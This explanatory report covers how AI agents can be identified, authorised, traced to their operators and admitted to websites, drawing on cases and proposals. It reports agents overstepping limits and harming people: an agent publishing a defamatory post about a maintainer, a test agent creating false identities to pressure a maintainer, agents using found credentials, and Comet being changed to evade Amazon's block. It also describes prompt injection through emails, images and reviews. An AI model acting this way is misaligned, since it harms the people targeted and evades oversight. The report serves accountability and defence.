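If four planners and six agents share the "events-admin" password, the firm cannot tell which of the ten changed the record. It also cannot stop one of them without changing the password for all ten, and Maria can truthfully say that she never touched the record. With delegated tokens, the firm can disable copy 18 within minutes, search the log for its other changes and ask Maria what she requested.

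Even the better entry doesn't show what caused the mistake. Maria may have typed 300, her assistant may have misread the email, or the email may have contained a hidden instruction. To find out, the firm would need to keep Maria's request, the email and the messages between the two agents. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, and they ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a form that others can verify. Recording intent is much harder than recording actions, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

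### The theft of the Drift tokens

An attacker who steals credentials held by software can do great damage, as users of Drift found in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat assistant that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Between 8 and 18 August, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts. Google's threat intelligence team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products.

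The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. It searched the copied records for passwords and access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began.

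Drift's AI had nothing to do with the theft, and a simple contact form with the same tokens would have been just as dangerous. The tokens gave wide access and worked for whoever held them, two of the faults that NIST later warned about. Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, reported that the attacker tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is one company's account of its own defences, but it supports NIST's advice to tie a token to its rightful holder. Short-lived tokens alone might not have helped, because Drift had to be able to renew its access around the clock, and an intruder in its systems could steal whatever it used for renewal.

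Agents can also misuse credentials themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, they found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's account of an independent investigation. NIST warns in its August post that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more. A company therefore has to clean up its old accounts, including those unrelated to AI, before it brings in agents.

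### Long chains, approvals and laptops

Delegation gets harder to follow as more agents join in. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that existing OAuth methods can represent one party acting for another, but don't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. The identity, the responsibility and the limits on access can become separated as the task is passed on. Maria's assistant, for instance, may have permission only to read customer records, but if the records agent will change them for anyone who asks, the assistant can in effect edit them.

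The token exchange standard partly meets this objection. A token can list earlier actors inside the current one, so the firm's log could name the assistant as well as the records agent. But under the standard, the receiving system must base its decision on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The token server decides whether permissions shrink at each step. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original context along the chain and help narrow the authority as agents pass it on. Within one company, the problem looks manageable even without a new standard. The events firm can make every agent go through its token server at each step and have its systems reject tokens that one agent has forwarded to another, though an outside agent would not be under the same rules.

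When an unpredictable agent has to ask permission before it acts, people soon stop reading the requests. Attackers already exploit this habit with ordinary logins by sending someone approval requests until the person taps "yes" to make them stop. NIST expects agents that ask too often to create the same habit in their users, and the log would then record human approvals given without thought. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, said at the conference covered by Biometric Update that some people now have over a hundred agents working for them. If each of a hundred agents asked five questions a day, their user would face more than one a minute throughout an eight-hour day.

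One remedy is to have the user approve a plan at the start, so that the agent asks again only before departing from it. Another is to ask only when the stakes are high, as the tenets suggest. The firm's rule about orders above 100 items would have produced a single question on Tuesday, and Maria would probably have noticed the number. But somebody has to choose such thresholds in advance, and a long plan can be as easy to approve unread as a pop-up. Forrest proposes requiring a live face scan for important decisions. A scan would show that a person rather than the agent gave the approval, but not that she had read what she was approving.

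Agents on laptops are harder to govern. Many employees run an agent under their own user account, where it can open their files, use their saved logins and issue commands in their name. The company's systems attribute the agent's actions to the employee. If Maria's assistant ran this way and changed the order directly, the log would name only Maria. The firm might not even know the agent exists, because nobody had to register it.

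NIST recommends running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where they can reach only certain files and tools, and inside software that restricts what they may do. It also reports a widespread belief that cloud services will offer better security, but expects local agents to persist because many developers prefer to work on their own machines. The sandbox works well for a company that manages its laptops strictly. But it stops the agent from using everything its owner can, which was part of the agent's appeal, so an employee with a deadline has good reason to get round it.

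### Outside the company's own accounts

A company pays for its own identity system, usually by buying software and employing people to run it, and it receives most of the benefit even if no other company does the same. It can also set and enforce its own rules. The events firm, for example, can refuse access to any agent without an owner, decide how long each token lasts and close an account without asking anyone. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with uses inside organisations because a company has more control over its agents there and can see more of what they do. They left outside agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort.

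NIST has since widened the project to include consumers' agents, but it acknowledges in its August post that these are harder to handle. A business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. It may not be able to tell the agent from a person, especially if the customer has handed over a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

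The system is weaker when an agent deals with another company, even if both companies are well run. A business that used Drift could limit what the assistant's token allowed and where it worked from, but it could not protect the copy that Salesloft held. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes much the same steps as the events firm's system, and notes that they work differently when delegation crosses an organisational boundary. The bakery cannot see the firm's directory or log, and it cannot disable copy 18. A token from the firm's server would be useless on the bakery's order form unless the two businesses had first agreed to recognise each other's credentials and settled what each permission allows. The firm could make such an agreement with a supplier it uses every month, but hardly with every bakery its agents might find online.

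## Tracing an agent to its operator on the open web

In February 2026 the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh had much the same trouble as the bakery, except that the agent damaged his reputation rather than his business. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. As Willison (2026) recounts, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task marked "Good first issue". Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person takes part and can show that they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the request.

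The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent searched the internet for information about Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

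Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that anyone can run on their own computer without registering. In a later post, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it did not identify the operator. He could only appeal publicly for the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

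The operator did so in mid-February, still without giving a name, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reports that the operator called the agent a "social experiment". It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He could not verify the operator's story, and the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

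The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, one of its test agents created several false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some of the developer's safeguards. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

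Shambaugh wants agents' owners to be traceable under rules that platforms must enforce. Operators could register before their agents act, or somebody could trace an agent to its operator after the agent has caused harm.

### Registration in advance

Online services already do part of the identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose. Banks must check who their customers are, so an agent's payment can be traced to a person. A GitHub account may be traceable only to a pseudonym, as the crabby-rathbun account was. GitHub could ask whoever sets up an agent's account to prove their identity once, and keep that identity off the public profile. If it had done so, Shambaugh could have sent his complaint to GitHub, which would have known whom to contact.

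Identity binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues expect some platforms to require it for that reason, and cite a fraud in which one person used many fake accounts to stream machine-made music. Identity binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal, which would help the bakery if the client denied ordering the cakes.

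Because a name doesn't predict conduct, Chan and colleagues also propose certificates about the agent itself, such as how it handles confidential information. Shambaugh would have liked to know whether a person read the agent's posts before they went out. An issuer could confirm this only by inspecting the agent's set-up or its logs, which may contain private material. Claims about future behaviour are even harder to verify, and Chan and colleagues warn that certificates could give a false sense of security. A careless issuer makes this worse, as TRUSTe did. Sometimes the counterparty can check the agent's work instead. Matplotlib's maintainers can test an agent's code whether or not they trust the agent, but this would not have warned them about the blog post.

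Certificates are easier to rely on between organisations that already deal with each other. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents. Two partners exchange their authorities' public keys, so they need no common authority above them. Suppose the events firm and a wholesaler do this. The firm gives its purchasing agent a certificate that names the firm and the agent's role. It can also issue a signed record of the model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) that it has approved. With each request, the agent then sends a signed report of what it is currently running. The wholesaler's software checks the certificate, compares the report with the approved record, and decides whether that firm is allowed to make the request. If an intruder takes over the firm's systems, the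 wholesaler can reject all of the firm's agents.

Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. Without any protection, 43% of the attacks failed, often because the model refused. With all the checks on, 84% failed. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results for three kinds of attack, but the failure rate for the other eleven rose by a similar amount, from 40% to 80%. The checks stopped every attempt to swap in a different model, which had always succeeded without them. They made no difference to prompt injection, which still worked about half the time. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as without the checks.

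The simulation ran in a single process, so it did not test signed reports sent from one organisation to another. A more serious weakness is that the report comes from the caller's own machine. The wholesaler would notice if someone had tampered with an honest firm's agent, but a dishonest firm, or an intruder who controlled the machine, could send a false report.

Agents that meet without prior arrangement need another method. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which whoever sets up an agent generates a key pair and registers an identifier for the agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs. Issuers can then sign credentials about the agent's abilities or permissions. Before dealing with the agent, another agent sends it a fresh challenge to check that it holds the right key and that its claims about its current state, such as its workload, are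 true. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the process took seconds and the fees stayed below a dollar.

Like a public key on its own, such an identifier doesn't reveal who runs the agent. An issuer would have to check the operator's legal identity and sign a credential confirming it. Xu and colleagues also assume that whoever sets up the agent does so correctly. This is reasonable if the danger is an outsider impersonating someone else's agent, but in Shambaugh's case the conduct of the person who set up the agent was in doubt.

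### Tracing after the harm

Registration depends on the operator's cooperation. *Who Owns This Agent?*, first published in May 2026 by a team based mainly at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, relies on the model's vendor instead. Most capable agents use a model that a vendor hosts. Each time the agent needs the model, it sends text to the vendor, which records that text against a customer's account. The victim can see what the agent does but not the account, and the vendor can see the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell from the attack on its systems in July that the agents were OpenAI's. The proposed protocol uses a marker to connect what the two sides know. For the bakery, it would work like this:

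1. The bakery reports the cake order to a body that vendors recognise, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team. That body places a marker where the agent will read it, for instance by answering the agent's apology with a message that quotes the reference number RMA-7T4Q19.
2. It notes when the agent read the message, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to every vendor that takes part.
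3. Each vendor searches its own records for that period. The body that made the request does not see unrelated conversations.
4. A vendor that finds the marker looks up the account. It can warn the customer, restrict or suspend the account, or hand over the result for an investigation or legal proceedings.

Tracing an agent with a marker is simplest when the agent answers messages. If it only initiates contact, someone has to guess where it will go next and place the marker there in advance. An agent that has finished its work and stopped reading will never pick up a new marker. But any passage the agent has already read will do if it is long enough, the time of reading is known, and nobody else sent the passage to a model in the same period. The comment Shambaugh wrote when he closed the pull request might therefore have worked. The operator's habit of switching models would not have prevented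 a match, because the search request goes to all participating vendors. However, one of those vendors would have had to be serving the agent when it read the comment.

A reference number is the easiest marker to find, but ordinary processing can destroy it. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent that summarises a long page may leave it out. The researchers therefore also tested markers made of several ordinary features of a text, such as a caller's mood, the topic and the style. Many conversations have an angry caller, but few under way at a given moment also have four other randomly chosen features. The vendor uses a classifier, a small program trained to recognise each feature, and reports a match when it finds enough of them.

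The researchers tried both kinds of marker in three settings. They generated 200,000 conversations with a language model, marked 10,000 real web pages from a public archive, and built an agent that attempted fifteen hacking challenges. In the conversations and the hacking challenges, a text search recovered every reference code that reached the model. On web pages, all the visible codes with reported results got through more than 60% of the time, even when a language model had first extracted the page's content.

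The markers made of features gave the results below, with five features planted each time and an operator who did nothing to hide.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were under way at a vendor during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. Requiring all five features on web pages cuts the false-match rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. *Who Owns This Agent?* treats the result as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review, not as proof. The web and hacking figures may also be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the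 unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material to analyse. None of the tests searched a real vendor's records.

For this to work, vendors would have to keep the text of each exchange for a limited time, together with the account and the exact time, and search these records on request. They would have to verify who was asking, limit and record the requests, and keep them secret from the operator. For markers made of features, they would also have to run the classifier over every session in the window. The researchers point out that vendors already keep such logs and run similar classifiers for safety.

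Investigators can already trace an operator through platform records, payments and court orders. The argument for the protocol is that repeating this work for every incident would take too long once agents are common. The protocol would probably help the bakery only if the police or an abuse team thought 300 cakes justified a request.

The vendor's record may also not identify the operator. If the events firm rents its agent from another company, the vendor's customer may be that company, which would have to look up the firm in its own records. How reliably an account identifies a person also depends on how well the vendor checks its customers' identities.

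### The case for anonymity

Registration would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage the expression of new ideas. An employee would have good reason not to use an agent to send evidence of fraud to a regulator if the agent carried their name. Even a system that shows the name to nobody has to store it, and an intruder may find it.

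Logging the activity linked to each agent ID creates a further risk. If the logs leaked, attackers could learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit often, then plant prompt injections there.

One reply is to use the trusted intermediary suggested for the bakery, which would release an operator's name only on defined grounds. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customers' details to criminal investigators. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask for a name and on what grounds. Releasing names on any complaint would leave the regulator's whistleblower no safer than before, but the bakery could hardly afford the court order that a stricter rule might require.

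The intermediary may not need to release the operator's name. Shambaugh wanted to learn how the agent had been configured and to have it shut down, and he was content for its operator to remain anonymous. He found some clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. An intermediary that could forward his message and confirm that the operator had received it would have given him most of what he wanted, though this would not be enough for the bakery, which is owed money.

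An operator could also prove that a real person is responsible for an agent without saying who, using what Adler and others (2024), cited by Chan and colleagues, call personhood credentials. If each person could get only one, a maintainer could tell whether five accounts urging approval of some code belonged to five people. These credentials would suit a discussion forum better than a bakery, which can't bill an unnamed person. An intermediary could meet both needs by issuing a credential without a name and keeping the name in case of a claim.

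Tracing doesn't require ordinary operators to register or identify themselves. But it depends on vendors keeping searchable records of their customers' conversations, and a wrong match would expose an innocent customer's sessions to a reviewer. A government could also misuse tracing by placing a marker in a leaked document and asking vendors which customer had given the document to a model. Limiting requests to authorised bodies would not help if an authorised body misused the system. Independent audits of the requests would offer some protection, at least in countries where the auditor can act against the government.

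### Agents that neither route reaches

Tracing can identify operators who never registered their agents, but only if the agent uses a participating vendor's model. This includes the many agents whose software runs on a laptop but sends requests to a model hosted by such a vendor. If the model also runs on the operator's own hardware, tracing fails because no vendor has a record.

| Agent | Can registration identify the operator? | Can tracing find the account? |
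|---|---|---|
| Registered, with a hosted model | Yes | Yes, if the vendor takes part |
| Unregistered, with a hosted model | No | Yes, if the vendor takes part |
| Registered, with a model on the operator's own hardware | Yes | No |
| Unregistered, with a model on the operator's own hardware | No | No |

Shambaugh says OpenClaw agents use a mix of commercial and open-source models. Operators can run open-source models themselves, and he expects those models to become more capable. The unregistered agents are the hardest to trace, and they include both harmless hobby projects and agents built for fraud.

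Even such an agent depends on other parties. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to submit its code and publish its attack. GitHub could refuse agents that have no registered operator, perhaps by requiring each agent to sign its web requests with a key linked to its operator. An honest hobbyist could then register and keep running their agent. But to refuse an unregistered agent, GitHub, like the bakery, would first have to recognise that it was an agent rather than a person.

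## Agents at the website door: dedicated channels or the human interface

Amazon ran into this recognition problem in August 2025, when it discovered an agent shopping in its store while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. The agent belonged to Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and used the same pages, buttons and forms as a human customer. A website can tolerate such agents or try to keep them out, and it can also offer them a separate agent channel. Amazon tried to keep Comet out, and the lawsuit that followed led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may use a website on their users' behalf, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

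### Amazon's complaint

Suppose a customer asks Comet, Perplexity's browser, to buy printer paper from Amazon. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Because the browser runs on the customer's own computer and can use the customer's login, the visit can look to Amazon like one from a regular customer on a familiar machine.

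*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which risked making returns difficult. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. When Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025, it asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got round the block. Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

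Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, mainly for security. If a criminal can hijack an agent with a prompt injection, the store needs to know which visits came from that agent so that it can monitor or restrict them. Amazon also wants to be able to turn agents away, mainly because it says they can give customers worse service. Kaba argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

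Perplexity replied on its blog that an assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. On this view, Amazon has no more right to reject a customer's software than to reject a customer who sends an employee. Perplexity also suspected that Amazon had a commercial motive, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

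Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, largely sides with Perplexity. The post accepts that an attacker could hide instructions in a product photo and make the agent buy something for the attacker, but argues that every browser has security flaws and that ordinary card fraud is probably easier. On the shopping experience, it argues that sellers pay Amazon to show their products high on the page, and that a customer who installs Comet has chosen to let an agent ignore those placements. The disguise also has precedents. A browser identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent header, and Chrome's contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" because websites have often withheld features from browsers they didn't recognise.

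This history explains why a new browser would copy Chrome's header, but it doesn't excuse changing the browser to evade a block aimed at it, if Kaba's account is right. An employee sent to a shop also has to leave when the owner asks. Amazon's comparison with a delivery app has a weakness too. A delivery app is a separate business between the restaurant and the diner. Perplexity's 2024 service, which bought through Perplexity's accounts, fits that description much better than Comet, which acts in the customer's account on the customer's machine.

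Amazon's two demands also work against each other. An agent that identifies itself is easy to exclude, so a developer who expects Amazon to exclude an agent has good reason to hide it. Developers would be more likely to identify their agents honestly if Amazon promised to admit any agent that met published conditions.

### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on a 2016 case about Power Ventures, a company that entered Facebook's site with passwords that users had shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. In March 2026, a district judge became the first judge to apply this reasoning to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent off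 Amazon until the case was decided, but the appeals court suspended it while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Perplexity, together with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. At the hearing in June, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

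On 4 August the court overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* traces this conclusion to the software's design, in which the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchange data only with the browser. The assistant itself couldn't violate the law, because the law applies to people and organisations and the court considered the assistant a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

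The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, notes that this may leave users exposed. If the customer is the one who enters, Amazon could in principle sue the customer, though a shop would presumably rather not. Goldman also expects expensive arguments over how much help a developer can give before a court treats it as the one entering.

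Amazon petitioned the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

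The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. When it launched the assistant, it had said that Muse could not see people's passwords. The block shows that Amazon can recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves. Few other websites have its resources, and a developer can respond quickly to a block, as Comet's did.

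On 1 December 2026 the district judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but allowed the claims about its assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's. That reasoning may not protect Perplexity on phones and tablets if the assistant works differently there.

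### A signature on each request

Website operators need a way to recognise agents, whatever the courts decide about excluding them. The User-Agent header can't reliably identify an agent, because any program can write "Chrome" in it. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to the agent's request. Engineers have been developing it since 2025 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards.

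Suppose the events firm runs its agent on a platform whose domain is agents.example. The platform publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its domain. When the agent opens the bakery's order page, the platform's software signs the request and adds three headers to it.

| Header | What it contains in this case | What the bakery uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | agents.example | Finding the key directory |
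| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, including the bakery's domain; a start time of 10:42 and an expiry time of 10:43; a fingerprint of the public key | Knowing what to check, and with which key |
| Signature | A long string of characters | Confirming that the holder of the private key signed those parts |

The bakery's web server, or more likely a company that filters traffic for it, then works through these steps:

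1. It downloads the key directory from agents.example, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It picks out the public key that matches the fingerprint.
3. It verifies the signature and confirms that the request is addressed to the bakery and has not expired.
4. It applies the bakery's own rules. The bakery might admit every agent from this platform, limit how many pages each can open, or refuse them all.

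A thief who copied the signature could not use it at another shop or the next day, because it covers the bakery's domain and the expiry time. The platform can also include a single-use number so the bakery can reject a second request with the same signature.

The signature identifies the platform, not the events firm. In its basic form, it also doesn't cover the contents of the order, and the bakery still can't tell whether the client approved them.

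OpenAI already signs its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way. That agent's browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can guard the private key. Signing would be harder for Comet, which runs on users' computers. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it, and if every copy had its own key, websites could use the keys to track users across the web. Perplexity's servers could produce each signature instead, but this would add a short delay.

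Web Bot Auth would probably not have prevented the dispute with Amazon. Amazon complained that Comet was posing as Chrome, and the signature only stops other programs from posing as Comet. An unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent whose developer doesn't want to identify it. Until enough agents sign their requests for websites to treat unsigned traffic with suspicion, the method mainly helps developers who expect websites to allow their agents.

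### Tools instead of pages

A signed agent still has to navigate a page designed for people. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 and an industry foundation now maintains, lets a business offer the agent a list of actions instead.

If the bakery set up an MCP server, the events firm's agent software would connect to it, agree on a version of the protocol and request the list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool needs. A tool called "place_order" might require a quantity, a collection date and a phone number. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the agent software sends the call with the values filled in. The bakery's own program then determines the response. For a quantity of 300, it could reply that orders above fifty need a deposit and give the amount.

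The agent doesn't have to locate a button in a screenshot, and the bakery can change its website without disrupting anyone's agent. But MCP doesn't by itself identify whose agent is calling. To find out, the bakery would have to require a login, usually with the OAuth tokens described earlier. It would also have to pay someone to build and maintain the server, though the company that supplies its online shop might do this for all its customers at once.

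France's public data platform, data.gouv.fr, runs an MCP server that lets agents search and read its datasets. This is an easy case for a public body because the data are already open to everyone, so it doesn't matter much whom an agent works for. A tax office that let agents file returns would need to know who had authorised each agent.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is meant for businesses that have their own agents. The bakery would publish an agent card, a file at a standard location listing its agent's name, skills, network address and accepted ways of logging in. The events firm's agent would read the card, log in and describe what it wanted. The bakery's agent would then open a task and report its status, and could pause to ask what colour the icing should be. A2A suits orders that take several exchanges to settle. However, the card describes the bakery's agent,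 so the bakery learns about the events firm's agent only through the login.

Unlike MCP and A2A, which take the agent away from the website, WebMCP keeps it there. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed WebMCP as a browser standard. The bakery's page would give the browser a list of functions, such as "check_date" or "add_to_basket", each with a description. An agent in the customer's browser could then call a function instead of looking for the right button, while the customer stayed logged in and watched the basket change. Google opened an early trial in Chrome in February 2026. WebMCP would suit an agent such as Comet if the shop wanted the agent on its site.

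Amazon offers websites that advertise its products a programming interface, a set of commands through which other software can use a service. According to Educated Guesswork, the interface's terms forbid building an app that imitates Amazon's own shopping app. An agent doesn't need such an interface because it can read the page instead, in effect using the human website as a programming interface that the owner never agreed to provide.

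### What a separate channel makes possible

Separating traffic is a common precaution. Payment companies keep the systems that hold card details apart from their other systems, and a home router can offer visitors a guest network that restricts what their devices can do. Chan and colleagues expect several benefits from separating agent traffic in the same way.

A dedicated channel could let a website see what agents as a group are doing. A bakery might find that one in five orders placed by agents is never collected, compared with one in a hundred placed by people. It could then ask for deposits only on agents' orders. Data from many such channels could help economists track how much of the economy agents handle.

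A separate channel for agents would also let the website shut them out in an emergency without shutting out people. Suppose a product review contains instructions that make every agent that reads it post the same review under ten other products. The text would spread like a computer worm. The shop could close the agent channel while people went on buying. Chan compares such measures to the rules by which stock exchanges halt trading to prevent extreme price movements.

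Closing the channel in an emergency works only if agents don't then switch to the ordinary website, as a capable agent may do. Unless developers build their agents to stop when a website closes its channel, the website still has to recognise agents among its visitors, which the channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

A third benefit is a smaller attack surface, because attackers have fewer places to hide instructions. A web page contains images, advertisements and layout code, and researchers have shown that what looks like faint noise in a picture can carry instructions to a model. A tool that returns only a product's name, price and delivery date leaves an attacker much less room, though a seller can still put a malicious sentence in the product's name.

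A channel can also have its own rules for reversing actions. The bakery could let either side cancel an agent's order within an hour, and wait until the hour had passed before buying ingredients. It could limit this rule to the agent channel, since people ordering a birthday cake for the same evening would not want the delay.

A website can get some of the benefit of a dedicated agent channel without building anything new. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could watch for visitors who click faster than people do, then monitor them more closely or limit what they can use. Because this method relies only on suspicion, it will catch some fast human users and miss any agent that waits between clicks. Picture puzzles meant to tell people from machines are unreliable too. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies selling protection against bots could instead mislead agents with irrelevant content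 or alter pages in ways people can't perceive, but they doubt this would keep working as models become harder to fool.

### Who gets let in

The main objection to a dedicated channel is that someone has to control access to it, and that party may have interests of its own. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* points out that Amazon demonstrated a shopping agent called "Buy for Me" in April 2025, so Perplexity might become a competitor. Amazon also expects to work eventually with some outside agents, which it would choose itself. Customer Experience Dive quotes an Amazon statement that it will "find ways to partner" with them, though for now the agents' prices and delivery estimates are often wrong.

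Chan describes less visible ways a website could favour some agents, such as letting them make more requests per minute or secretly exempting them from its defences against bots. When he wrote, it was unclear whether this would happen, and he recommended that governments watch for it before taking further action. Amazon has since tried to block agents from two other technology companies. Its complaints about disguise and passwords may be sincere, but an outsider would struggle to tell a security decision from a commercial one. It would be easier to tell if Amazon published its conditions and applied them equally to its own agent.

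Excluding agents also limits what users can do. People already use software to block advertisements, translate pages or read them aloud, though many websites would prefer that they didn't. Educated Guesswork cites the principle, common among browser engineers, that the user's needs come before the website's. For people who cannot use a mouse or see the screen, an agent may be the only practical way to shop without help. If they could use only the agents each website approved, a new developer would have to negotiate with thousands of websites before its agent was much use to them.

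The principle is most convincing when an action affects only the user. Skipping the sponsored products harms nobody with a right to complain, even if it costs Amazon money. An order for 300 cakes that nobody collects harms the bakery, which has as much reason to set conditions for an agent as for a stranger on the phone.

A channel may also be used by too few agents, in which case monitoring it will miss most incidents and closing it will stop few agents. Chan and colleagues worry less about ordinary software using the agents' channel, since the same restrictions would apply to that software. Many small businesses will have no channel, so an agent ordering from them will have to use the web form.

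### Whether agents still need the help

In January 2025 Chan and colleagues argued that encouraging the use of agent channels could be "time-sensitive". Agents then had trouble with human interfaces, which gave developers a reason to prefer something simpler, but that reason would weaken as agents improved.

Early experiments supported the first half of this argument. Song and others (2024), whom Chan and colleagues cite, tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark containing working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and similar services. Agents that could only browse completed about 15% of the tasks. Agents that could only use programming interfaces did better, and those that could switch between the two did best, at 38.9%. Combining them probably helps because a programming interface rarely covers everything a website can do.

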